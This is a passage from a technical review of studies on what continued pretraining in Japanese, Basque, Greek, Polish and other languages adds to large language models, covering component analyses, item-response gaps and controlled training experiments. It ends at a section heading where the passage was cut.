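Most of the evidence so far compares one model before and after continued pretraining, so each result may depend on the base model or the training text. Researchers can reduce this dependence by looking for patterns across dozens of existing models. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) did this for Japanese in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*. They concluded that Japanese text mainly improves answers to questions about Japan and translation into Japanese, while most other abilities carry over from English.

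### The models and tests

The study is observational: the researchers trained no models, but gave the same 19 tests to 35 models that developers had already released. The approach comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which tested 77 pretrained models and found that a few underlying capabilities could describe most of the differences in their scores.

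Fifteen of the 35 models are adaptations that had continued pretraining on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese. Five are Japanese models trained from scratch, 11 are English models and four are multilingual. Nearly all have 6 to 72 billion parameters. Saito and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning can raise some scores for reasons unrelated to the pretraining text.

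They also tested the English model families that the adapted models started from. Without them, a high score for an adapted model might only mean that its developers had picked a strong base model. Llama 2 7B, for example, can serve as a control for Swallow 7B, which had the same pretraining plus 100 billion more tokens.

Ten of the tests are in Japanese and nine in English. Three of the Japanese tests are translations of English ones: JMMLU (exam questions), MGSM (school arithmetic) and JHumanEval (writing code). Two others, NIILC and JEMHopQA, contain questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, many of them about Japanese history, geography and public figures. The rest of the Japanese tests cover common sense, reading comprehension, summarization, and news translation in both directions.

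### Correlations between tests

A correlation between two tests measures how strongly doing well on one goes with doing well on the other. For each test, the researcher calculates a value *z* for each model by subtracting the average score of all the models from that model's score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. A model that did better than average has a positive *z*. The correlation is the average, over all the models, of *z* on the first test times *z* on the second. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect line as the other rises.

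Scores on the English tests correlated with scores on their Japanese translations at 0.91 for exam questions, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for code. NIILC scores correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests, and English-to-Japanese translation scores had almost no correlation with them. The negative correlations probably reflect which models were available, since the strongest English models had seen little Japanese and the Japanese models trained from scratch were small and weaker in English.

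### Principal component analysis

With 19 tests there are 171 pairs to correlate, which is too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. It starts from the table of *z* values, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and looks for a set of weights, one per test, whose squares add up to 1. A model's score on the component is the weighted sum

*s* = *u*₁*z*₁ + *u*₂*z*₂ + … + *u*₁₉*z*₁₉.

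The first component uses the weights *u* that spread the models' scores *s* as widely as possible. The second uses the weights that capture the most remaining spread while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those on the first, and so on. The weights are called loadings, and a test with a loading near zero on a component contributes almost nothing to it.

In the Japanese study, the first component explained 65.2% of the variance in scores on 19 tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1. The next three explained 15.4%, 7.0% and 3.2%. Most tests contributed about equally to the first component, so Saito and colleagues interpret it as general ability. The second depended mostly on NIILC, JEMHopQA and English-to-Japanese translation, and the third on arithmetic and code. They could not interpret the fourth.

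They repeated the analysis on only the 20 models trained from scratch and found almost the same components, the first two of which explained 65.6% and 17.0% of the variance. The table shows how much of the variance in each Japanese test these two components explain among the 20 models. Its percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published loadings, which are rounded.

| Japanese test | First (general) component | Second component |
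|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (JMMLU) | 84% | 6% |
| Arithmetic (MGSM) | 78% | 3% |
| Commonsense | 78% | 1% |
| Reading comprehension | 72% | 5% |
| Summaries | 72% | 4% |
| Writing code (JHumanEval) | 66% | 8% |
| Translation, Japanese to English | 66% | 20% |
| Translation, English to Japanese | 1% | 94% |
| Questions on Japan (NIILC) | 3% | 94% |
| Questions on Japan (JEMHopQA) | 4% | 74% |

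The difference between reading and writing is clearest in the two translation tests. Scores for translating out of Japanese mostly follow general ability, while scores for translating into Japanese follow the second component almost entirely. Llama 3.1's translation scores in the Estonian study showed the same pattern.

### Compute budgets for each language

To find out what drives the components, Saito and colleagues defined a compute budget for each language as the number of parameters in a model times the number of training tokens in that language. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 2 billion Japanese tokens by their estimate, and Swallow 7B on about 102 billion, so Swallow's Japanese budget is 51 times as large while its English budget is the same. Because the budget also depends on model size, Llama 3 70B has a larger Japanese budget than Swallow 7B, although it was trained on about a seventh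 as much Japanese text.

They then compared the logarithm of each budget with the models' scores on the components. The general component correlated at 0.916 with the English budget (27 models). The second correlated at 0.779 with the Japanese budget (25 models), but at only 0.164 with the English one. The researchers conclude that knowledge of Japan and the ability to translate into Japanese come from Japanese text and grow with its amount, while reading comprehension and commonsense in Japanese can come from training on English.

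If they are right, continued pretraining adds local knowledge and one linguistic skill, writing the language. But the analysis can't show which it adds more of, because both belong to the same component. It may also overstate the knowledge gained. Models answered NIILC and JEMHopQA in Japanese and were scored on character overlap with the correct answer, so a model that knew the facts but wrote poor Japanese would score lower. Summarization also requires written Japanese, but its scores follow general ability, which is some evidence against this explanation. Neither test on Japan has an English version here, so the check that made the Basque results convincing isn't possible.

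### Objections to the general component

The two versions of a test contain the same questions, so a model that is lucky on one may be lucky on the other, which could inflate the correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Saito and colleagues estimated how large this effect could be. MGSM has 250 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation across models was 24.6 points. Chance therefore explains less than 2% of the variance, and using different questions in each language would barely change the correlation.

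The reply addresses luck but not a bigger limit. A correlation does not measure how high the scores are, so if every model scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, the correlation would still be perfect. In Takase and Honda's results, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 78.8 on the arithmetic questions in English and 53.2 in Japanese, while its Swallow adaptation scored 76.8 and 60.0. Japanese training therefore does seem to have helped, despite the high correlation between languages.

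The claim that reading and commonsense need no Japanese training also conflicts with earlier work, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge. They reviewed 15 studies of models for languages other than English. Eight reported that training on the target language improved commonsense, and one reported no change. For reading comprehension, six reported gains and three reported no change. Their own scores also suggest that Japanese training helps, because among the smaller models, the adapted ones tended to beat the English ones on the Japanese tests, except in arithmetic and code.

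The two findings are probably compatible. The sample mixes models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and size probably affects reading comprehension much more than a few billion tokens of Japanese do. Principal component analysis picks out the largest differences first, so a modest gain from continued pretraining can be hidden in the general component. Comparing a model before and after continued pretraining holds size constant, so it can detect that gain.

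### Objections to the second component

The names of the components are interpretations, and a different method gives a somewhat different set of components. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a paper on economic tests of AI, explains that a principal component maximises total variance and so absorbs noise specific to one test, whereas factor analysis counts only the variance that tests share. This noise is a concern for a component based on three tests.

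Saito and colleagues checked these results with a form of factor analysis that lets the factors correlate. The Japanese factor and the factor for arithmetic and code appeared again, but a factor for English ability replaced the general factor. A fourth factor depended mostly on Japanese commonsense and reading comprehension. They treat it as a leftover because its correlation with the Japanese budget was only 0.241, against 0.788 with the English budget. It could also reflect a partly separate ability to understand Japanese, which needs only a little Japanese text and then improves with the model's general strength.

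The weak correlation between the second component and the English budget (0.164) is also less informative than it looks. The method forces the two components to be uncorrelated, and the first closely follows the English budget, so the second component's correlation with that budget cannot exceed about 0.4 in either direction. The second component's correlation with the Japanese budget (0.779) has no such limit and is better evidence.

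One weakness of that figure is that some of its token counts are guesses. Saito and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of Llama 3's training text was Japanese, or 15 billion tokens, while Takase and Honda estimated 1.8% for the closely related Llama 3.1. If the higher share applies to both models, the Japanese adaptation of Llama 3 8B increased its exposure to Japanese text by about a third rather than almost eightfold.

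The repeat analysis of models trained from scratch is also less independent than it seems. It gave the same correlation to three decimals, 0.779, but the Japanese budget was known for only ten of the 20 models. Five of those ten are Llama models trained on very little Japanese, and the other five are Japanese models trained on a lot. A difference between the two groups could produce a correlation that high even if extra Japanese text made no difference within either group.

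The adapted models also differ in their base models, the quality of their training text and the amount of English mixed in. Seven of the 15 belong to the Swallow family, which several of the same researchers built, so the models are not independent. When Saito and colleagues left out one model at a time, the loadings hardly changed, so no single model drives the result, but the Swallow family as a whole still could.

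### Newer Japanese models

Takase and Honda repeated the compute-budget comparison on newer, instruction-trained Japanese models. They averaged scores on two translated tests (arithmetic and a harder version of MMLU) and on three tests of Japanese culture. Scores on the translated tests correlated with the logarithm of total training compute (R² = 0.60), while scores on the cultural tests correlated with the compute used for Japanese training alone (R² = 0.57).

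The table uses their scores to show the average change from the base model, in points, for each of four adapted models on the Japanese versions of the tests.

| Adapted model | Japanese tokens added | Translated tests | Tests of Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeneko 32B | 18 billion | +8 | 0 |
| ELYZA 32B | 20 billion | −3 | +8 |
| ABEJA 32B | 70 billion | −23 | +14 |
| Swallow 8B | 210 billion | +7 | +27 |

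Gains on the cultural tests increase with the amount of Japanese training text, while changes on the translated tests have no clear relation to it. All four models had continued pretraining, so the pattern can't come from a contrast between English and Japanese models. Swallow's score on one of the cultural tests, a multiple-choice subset of JMMLU, rose from 71.6 to 85.7. Writing better Japanese could hardly explain that gain, though reading it better might contribute.

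Four models is a small sample, however, and the smallest gained most, perhaps because it had the most to learn. Instruction training also affects the figures. Bakeneko's base model had none, and its translated MMLU score rose in both English and Japanese. ABEJA's large loss comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where its score in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8. When Takase and Honda had the model reason in English about the same Japanese questions, it scored 83.2, so it could still understand the questions.

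Models trained from scratch followed the same trend as those adapted by continued pretraining. Sarashina2.2, which has only 3 billion parameters but was trained on an estimated 2.3 trillion tokens of Japanese, averaged 67 on the cultural tests, close to Swallow 8B's 70. Takase and Honda conclude that a model needs as much Japanese text to acquire cultural knowledge through continued pretraining as it does when trained from scratch.

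### Danish and Korean

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024), the closest equivalent for another language, found no separate local component. It gave 83 models eight tests in Danish, and one principal component explained 75% of the variance in scores. Factor analysis also supported a single factor. The test that contributed most to that factor was the Danish citizenship test, which has 605 questions on the country's society, culture and history, so models that did well on the other tests also tended to know more about Denmark.

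The Danish results may differ from the Japanese ones because of the study's design. Only one of the eight tests focuses on local facts, and a separate factor for local knowledge would need several tests that vary together. None of the tests is in English, so the analysis can't distinguish general ability from ability in Danish. The strongest models were large commercial ones such as GPT-4, which had probably been trained on a lot of Danish text, and the sample had no Danish counterpart to the heavily trained Japanese models. A general factor is also common in English tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common tests.

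The Danish study also shows that the measured effect of training on Danish can depend on the test format. A version of Mistral 7B tuned on Danish scored 43% on the citizenship test and the original scored 45%, a difference within the margin of error. When the models had to answer without seeing the choices, and the researchers matched each answer to the closest choice, the Danish version scored 59% and the original 41%.

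Korean results look more like the Japanese ones. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) has 938 short questions about Korean culture that models must answer in their own words. Two Korean models, HCX SEED (14 billion parameters) and Kanana 1.5 (8 billion), got 31.6% and 27.7% right. Llama 3.1 70B got 15.6% and Qwen 3 32B got 10.5%. The ranking differed substantially from the one on SimpleQA, an English test of the same design. Naver, whose researchers also wrote the test, made HCX SEED but not Kanana.

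Models built for Korean did not always score well. VARCO-8B, another Korean model, got 5.3%, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 27B, a multilingual model from Google, got 28.3%, while the 32-billion-parameter Korean model EXAONE 4.0 got 17.2%. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) similarly found that large foreign models did far better than Nordic-Llama3-8B on a culture test in Norwegian. General strength can evidently make up for less exposure to a language, so comparisons between models of very different sizes can hide what local text adds.

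### Studies of many languages at once

Studies of dozens of languages also find that a model's general ability matters most. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) divided the variance in scores among model, test and language for seven models and 63 languages. On nine tests that mostly require knowledge, the choice of model accounted for 66.7% of the variance. However, five of the nine are versions of MMLU, and local knowledge can make little difference on translated American exams.

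In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by collecting more than 220,000 questions from local sources in 91 languages. They separated regional facts that English reference works cover well from those that mostly appear in local sources. All 23 models listed in their results did worse on the second kind, by an average of about 14 points for both the leading commercial models and the open ones. Rankings in individual languages mostly followed the overall ranking, but the best model overall, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was beaten in 36 of the 91 languages, by a statistically significant margin in eight of them.

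Romanou and colleagues also tested whether general ability is enough to close the gap between languages. They compared open models of different sizes on questions that don't depend on any region, both in the original wording and in English translation. Larger models did better overall, but they found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language shrank with size. This seems to conflict with the idea that the ability to read Japanese simply follows general ability, though most of the 91 languages have far less text on the web than Japanese does.

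## Estimating comprehension and knowledge separately

A model that scores lower in Greek than in English on questions about Greece may lack knowledge of the country, or it may have the knowledge but misinterpret the Greek. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes statistically. In June 2026 they published results for 79 models on global and local questions, asked both in English and in one of 13 other languages. Five of the models had each been adapted to a single language. They conclude that adaptation improved comprehension in all five but added cultural knowledge only for Greek and Polish. The evidence for better comprehension is fairly good, but the claim about knowledge is much weaker because their measure tracks which language gives a model better access to its knowledge, not how much knowledge it has.

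### Ability and difficulty

The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is

σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Zhang and colleagues use the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty.

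A fitting program estimates the abilities and difficulties by starting with guesses and adjusting them until the predicted chances match the models' actual right and wrong answers as closely as possible. A question that only the strongest models answer correctly gets a high difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers fix the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero.

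Each model has a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, but a question has the same difficulty in both languages. Difficulty therefore cancels out, and the difference between a model's abilities in the two languages on the same set is a difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a right answer.

Within one set, ability tracks accuracy almost exactly (the average correlation is 0.996), so the log-odds scale mainly matters for comparing gaps between easy and hard sets. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% is 1.2 units because it triples the errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% is only 0.4.

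### The three gaps

For each model and language, the researchers calculate three quantities:

- **GlobalGap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on global questions.
- **LocalGap:** the same difference on local questions.
- **KnowledgeGap:** LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

GlobalGap should reflect only how well the model handles each language. LocalGap reflects this too, along with any advantage from asking about a place in its own language. Subtracting GlobalGap is meant to leave only that advantage.

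Krikri-8B, a Greek adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B, has a GlobalGap of −0.44. If it has a 70% chance of answering a global question correctly in English, its chance in Greek is about 60%. Its LocalGap is +0.39, so a 50% chance on a local question in English becomes a 60% chance in Greek. Its KnowledgeGap is 0.39 − (−0.44) = 0.83. Krikri's weaker Greek should have lowered its LocalGap by 0.44 as well, so the advantage of asking local questions in Greek must be 0.83 for the LocalGap to reach +0.39.

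The global questions are 2,058 items per language from Global MMLU. The local questions come from exam collections written in each language, and native speakers selected the ones that need local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English, and native speakers checked the translations. The number of local questions ranges from about 1,000 in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean to 75 in Polish and 73 in Japanese.

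### Results for models in general

GlobalGap was negative in every case in the main results and averaged −0.79, enough to lower a 70% chance to 51%. It was smallest in French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44) and largest in languages with little text online, averaging −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali.

LocalGap was positive on average in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but negative or near zero in most other languages. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases and had no clear relation to the amount of text available in a language. It was larger for models from the region concerned. On Chinese questions, for example, it averaged 1.44 for models built in China and 0.74 for the others.

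Zhang and colleagues also tested four commercial models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models were strong enough in most of the 13 languages to have some of the smallest GlobalGaps. In most cases they answered local questions better in the local language than in English, so the local-language advantage is visible without any correction.

The researchers conclude that models do worse in a local language largely because of limited proficiency and not because they lack cultural knowledge. But a positive KnowledgeGap doesn't rule out missing knowledge, because a model that knew hardly anything about Nepal could still have one if it recalled the little it knew more easily in Nepali.

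### Studies that compared raw scores

The three gaps help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which language to use for local questions. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short questions about everyday life, such as what age children start preschool. They adapted each question to several countries and asked it in English and in the local language.

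On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models such as Bloomz-7B, which were trained on little or no Persian. On Zhang and colleagues' account, the models may have had better access to facts about Iran in Persian, but their weak Persian cancelled out that advantage.

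Ying and colleagues couldn't test that account, because they had no culturally neutral questions. Their comparison questions were about the United States, which makes them local questions for English. The models usually did better on the American questions even when asked in another language. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 74.5 on American questions in Spanish and 58.9 on questions about Spain.

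Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Language Specific Knowledge*, asked whether some knowledge is easier for a model to use in one language than in another. They translated three sets of multiple-choice questions, two on cultural norms and one on social common sense, into 15 languages and told nine models to reason in each language. They then grouped similar questions and recorded which language worked best for each group. Choosing the language this way improved accuracy on the harder set of cultural questions by 10.4% relative to the best alternative method.

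Models often answered best in a language unrelated to the culture they were asked about. On one group of questions about Chinese customs, some models did best in Italian, Portuguese or Russian, and others in Chinese. Qwen3-8B did best in Portuguese on nearly 80% of the groups of social common-sense questions. Several languages sometimes tied for first place, so chance may have decided some of these results. A model is unlikely to have learned Chinese customs mainly from Italian text, so the language in which it answers best is poor evidence of where it learned the facts.

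*Do You Know About My Nation?* found the opposite of Ying and colleagues' main result. On 49,280 questions about nine countries, the eight models tested often showed more cultural knowledge in English than in the country's main language. Both results are possible if raw scores in the local language reflect both weaker comprehension and better access to local knowledge. *MultiLoKo* (2025), which tested local knowledge in 31 languages, warns that differences between models are also hard to interpret without their training data. A model that answers local questions well in English may have been trained on more English text about the place.

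### A positive KnowledgeGap without better access

The subtraction assumes that weak comprehension lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every question. But by the earlier arithmetic, weak comprehension should matter less where the model knows fewer of the answers.

In the example below, a model understands 95% of questions in English and 70% in the local language. It knows the answers to 80% of global questions and 40% of local ones, and it knows the same facts in both languages. Each question has four choices, and the model guesses when it doesn't understand the question or doesn't know the answer.

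| Questions | Score in English | Score in the local language | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 82.0% | 67.0% | −0.81 |
| Local | 53.5% | 46.0% | −0.30 |

In this invented example, the KnowledgeGap is +0.51 although the local language gives no better access to anything. Guessing is not the main cause, since it is still 0.46 without guessing. The invented numbers are close to the real ones for Greek, where the average general-purpose model in the study has gaps of about −0.77, −0.26 and +0.51.

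This means that a KnowledgeGap of this size could come just from weak Greek and limited knowledge of Greece. The Greek figure of 98% is therefore less impressive than it looks, though this doesn't prove that it is an artefact.

A positive LocalGap is better evidence. If a model knows the same facts in both languages but understands the local language less well, it must score lower on local questions in the local language. The four commercial models mostly scored higher on local questions in the local language and lower on global ones, which suggests that some knowledge is easier to use in the local language. Etxaniz and colleagues found the same pattern in the Basque models.

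Translation could also account for part of KnowledgeGap. The global questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language, so awkward translation would lower accuracy in the local language on global questions and in English on local ones. Both effects raise KnowledgeGap, but probably only slightly. If translation lowers accuracy by about 2 points in each direction, as Lin and colleagues' Chinese experiment suggests, it adds about 0.2 to KnowledgeGap.

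### Five adapted models

Zhang and colleagues compared each of the five adapted models with the average of the general-purpose models in the same language. The general-purpose averages below are calculated from the published differences, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Adapted model | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | KnowledgeGap, general-purpose models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
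| Krikri-8B (Greek) | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B (Greek) | −0.47 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.50 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B (Polish) | −0.41 | +0.75 | +1.16 | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind (Persian) | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.69 | +0.85 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B (Arabic) | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.54 | +0.70 | −0.16 |

All five models have a positive LocalGap, and their GlobalGaps are closer to zero than the average by 0.25 to 0.52. The researchers take this to mean that adaptation narrows the gap in proficiency between English and the local language. From the last column, they infer that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved proficiency in Persian and Arabic.

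"Fine-tuning" is a misleading description. Supervised fine-tuning normally means training on example instructions and answers, but continued pretraining played a part in all five models:

- **Krikri:** Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025), in *Krikri*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on 110 billion tokens, about 60% of them Greek.
- **Meltemi:** Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues (2024), in *Meltemi*, continued the pretraining of Mistral 7B on 54.5 billion tokens, of which 43.4 billion were Greek.
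- **Bielik-Minitron:** Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, removed a third of the parameters of a larger Polish model, Bielik 11B v3, and trained what remained to imitate the original. The continued pretraining happened earlier, when Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik 11B v3*, enlarged Mistral 7B and adapted it to Polish.
- **PersianMind:** Rostami, Salemi and Dousti (2024), in *PersianMind*, trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian. They used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves most of the original ones fixed. They alternated this with instruction training.
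- **AceGPT-v2:** The paper that Zhang and colleagues cite for this model is Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*. It describes continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens of mixed text, including Arabic, English, Chinese and code, followed by 10 billion tokens of Arabic that a small model had cleaned up and rewritten.

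The amount of new text may explain part of the difference between languages. PersianMind was trained on less than a twentieth as much text in its target language as either Greek model, with a method that changes less of the network. Its instruction training also included 100,000 translated practice questions distributed with MMLU, the source of the global questions. These may have helped it more with global than with local questions, which would lower its KnowledgeGap. Neither explanation fits AceGPT-v2 as well as it fits PersianMind.

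### What KnowledgeGap misses

KnowledgeGap compares two languages, so it does not change when a model gains knowledge it can use equally well in both. For example, continued pretraining on Greek could double a model's knowledge of Greece, but KnowledgeGap would stay the same if the model's log-odds rose equally in Greek and English.

The Basque experiments show that this is a real problem. The table gives the same three gaps in log-odds, calculated from BertaQA scores before and after training on Basque. The conversion to log-odds leaves out the fitted difficulties, but this should make little difference because ability and accuracy correspond so closely.

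| Base model | Local score in English | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 → 62.6 | −1.08 → −0.07 | −0.48 → +0.10 | +0.60 → +0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 → 61.7 | −0.59 → −0.19 | −0.22 → +0.17 | +0.37 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 57.0 → 74.7 | −0.15 → −0.10 | −0.14 → +0.17 | +0.01 → +0.27 |

The higher scores in English show that all three models learned about the Basque Country, but KnowledgeGap fell for Llama 2 70B, stayed the same for another model and rose for the third. Llama 2 70B's Basque was the weakest to begin with. The fall would be expected if part of its original KnowledgeGap came only from weak comprehension, because that part disappears as comprehension improves.

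The small negative differences for Persian and Arabic therefore do not show that those models learned no local facts. AceGPT-v2 had the largest improvement in GlobalGap of the five (0.52), so its KnowledgeGap could have fallen for the same reason as Llama 2 70B's. Liang and colleagues also found that their model scored 50.2 on ArabicMMLU, the source of the Arabic local questions, while its base model scored 45.8. Better Arabic could explain that gain too, since they asked the questions only in Arabic.

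By the same reasoning, better comprehension alone should have lowered KnowledgeGap for Greek and Polish, but KnowledgeGap increased. This suggests that some facts are easier for the models to use in Greek or Polish than in English. Continued pretraining could have added those facts, or it could have made facts already in the models easier to recall in the target language.

### The comparison with other models

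Comparing each adapted model with its own base model would be better than comparing it with the average of many other models. The general-purpose models in the study have up to 128 billion parameters, and both LocalGap and KnowledgeGap tend to grow with size. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore look worse than the average even if training had improved it. The average also includes models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which are newer than some of the base models. PersianMind, for example, started from Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023.

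GlobalGap can also shrink because a model gets worse at English, as happened with the Estonian-only model. Voukoutis and colleagues report that Meltemi scored about 20 points higher than Mistral 7B on Greek tests and about 6 points lower on English ones, so its weaker English probably explains some of its smaller gap. This is less of a concern for Krikri, because Roussis and colleagues report that its English scores were 0.8 points above those of Llama 3.1 8B after a final phase of training on high-quality text and synthetic questions.

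The small number of questions also limits the comparison. If about half the answers are right and the answers are independent, the standard error of one model's KnowledgeGap is roughly 0.12 in Greek, 0.11 in Arabic, 0.22 in Persian and 0.33 in Polish. The Persian difference of −0.16 is well within that error, and the Polish difference of +0.40 is only slightly larger. Only the Greek differences, at roughly three and four standard errors, are clearly too large to be chance. They come from two models built by the same research centre, so even they are weak evidence about adaptation in general.

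A better test is possible for Krikri, because Zhang and colleagues also tested its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. If Krikri has a higher ability than Llama 3.1 8B on the Greek local questions asked in English, it has probably learned new facts about Greece. The same check for the other four models would require testing their base models, which were not among the 79.

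## Experiments that vary the training text

Finished models such as Krikri and AceGPT-v2 differ in base model, training text and training method, so it is hard to tell which of these produced a given score. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one base model several times with the same settings and changing only the text. Any difference in scores then comes from the text, apart from chance variation between runs, which makes this the strongest design for finding out what continued pretraining adds.

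Training runs are expensive, so few teams repeat one to measure how much the results vary by chance. Replacing one text with another also tends to change several things, such as topic, quality and style. The Persian experiment deleted only the sentences about the subjects covered by its test, so it came unusually close to changing one thing.

### Basque with and without English

Elhady and colleagues continued pretraining several models, once on the Basque corpus alone and once with English making up 20% of the tokens. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, so the runs without English included more Basque. In the table, "Basque tests" is the average accuracy on the four tests used for Latxa (proficiency, reading, trivia and public-service exams), where guessing gives about 25.6%.

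| Base model | Text added | Perplexity in Basque | Basque tests | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 13.66 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
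| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

The adapted Llama 2 models predict Basque text about equally well whether or not their additional training text included English, but their test scores differ widely. The 7B model trained on Basque alone gained less than 2 points on the Basque tests and stayed close to chance. On school maths problems in Basque, where it had to write out the answer, it got 1.9% right, compared with 2.4% for the base model and 9.6% for the model also trained on English.

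The pattern test, Copain, helps explain why. It measures whether a model can infer a task from solved examples, and it contains no words. A prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79" and then an unsolved list, so the model has to infer that it should pick the largest number. Other tasks ask for the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd one, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. The test has 1,050 items. Knowing Basque doesn't help, so any fall in the score reflects damage to the general skill that few-shot tests depend on. Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%, and Llama 2 7B scored well below that after training on Basque alone.

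In the first few steps of Basque-only training, the 7B model's pattern score dropped almost to zero, then recovered slowly and only partly. With English in the mixture, the score dipped slightly during the first 2,000 steps and then held steady. Basque test scores rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English, but showed no similar jump in the run without it. Perplexity fell along nearly the same curve in both runs, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have missed the problem.

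Fitting text in a language therefore does not by itself give a model usable ability in that language. Both 7B models trained on the same Basque corpus, but the one that also trained on English text scored 44.5% on Basque trivia, compared with 34.1% for the Basque-only model and 29.5% for the base model. The Basque-only model may well have stored many of the same facts without being able to produce them in the test's format. An unchanged score after continued pretraining is weak evidence that a model learned nothing about a place, unless its few-shot ability survived.

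### What the English text contributes

Two further experiments make it unlikely that the English text helped by refreshing facts covered by the tests. In one, Elhady and colleagues included English only in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, and the 7B model scored 35.1% on the Basque tests, slightly better than with English throughout. In the other, they used no English and, after each step, replaced the parameters with a weighted average of the old values (92%) and the new ones (8%). This model scored 34.9%.

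Like mixing in English, these methods slow the change in the model's parameters. After 100 steps, the Basque-only model's parameters had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the model also trained on English, and after 1,000 steps, fifteen times as far. Elhady and colleagues conclude that a sudden switch of language changes the model too much too quickly, and that English helps mainly by making the switch more gradual.

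Limiting the change too tightly doesn't work either. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the Basque-only model kept most of its pattern score (39.6) and reached a perplexity of 3.68, but it scored only 28.0% on the Basque tests. The researchers think the constraint kept it from learning Basque properly. If so, perplexity is an even poorer guide to competence than it seemed, since this model predicted Basque text almost as well as the others.

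The effect of English was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at under 1 point on the Basque tests, and was 3.4 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Both models could already predict Basque text fairly well, so the switch was probably less abrupt. This fits the Estonian study, where Llama 3.1 learned as much trivia from Estonian text alone as from a mixture.

Elhady and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on Arabic and Indonesian web text. The test collections for these languages separate questions on language from questions on local culture. When the training text included English, scores on the language questions rose by about 4 points in both languages, while scores on local culture rose by 4.0 points in Indonesian and 0.6 in Arabic. But all of these scores are within eight points of chance, and the pattern score fell to about chance in both languages even with English included. A model with a pattern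 score that low can't show much of what it knows, so the small gain on Arabic culture is weak evidence about how much it learned.

### Ordinary web pages or educational ones

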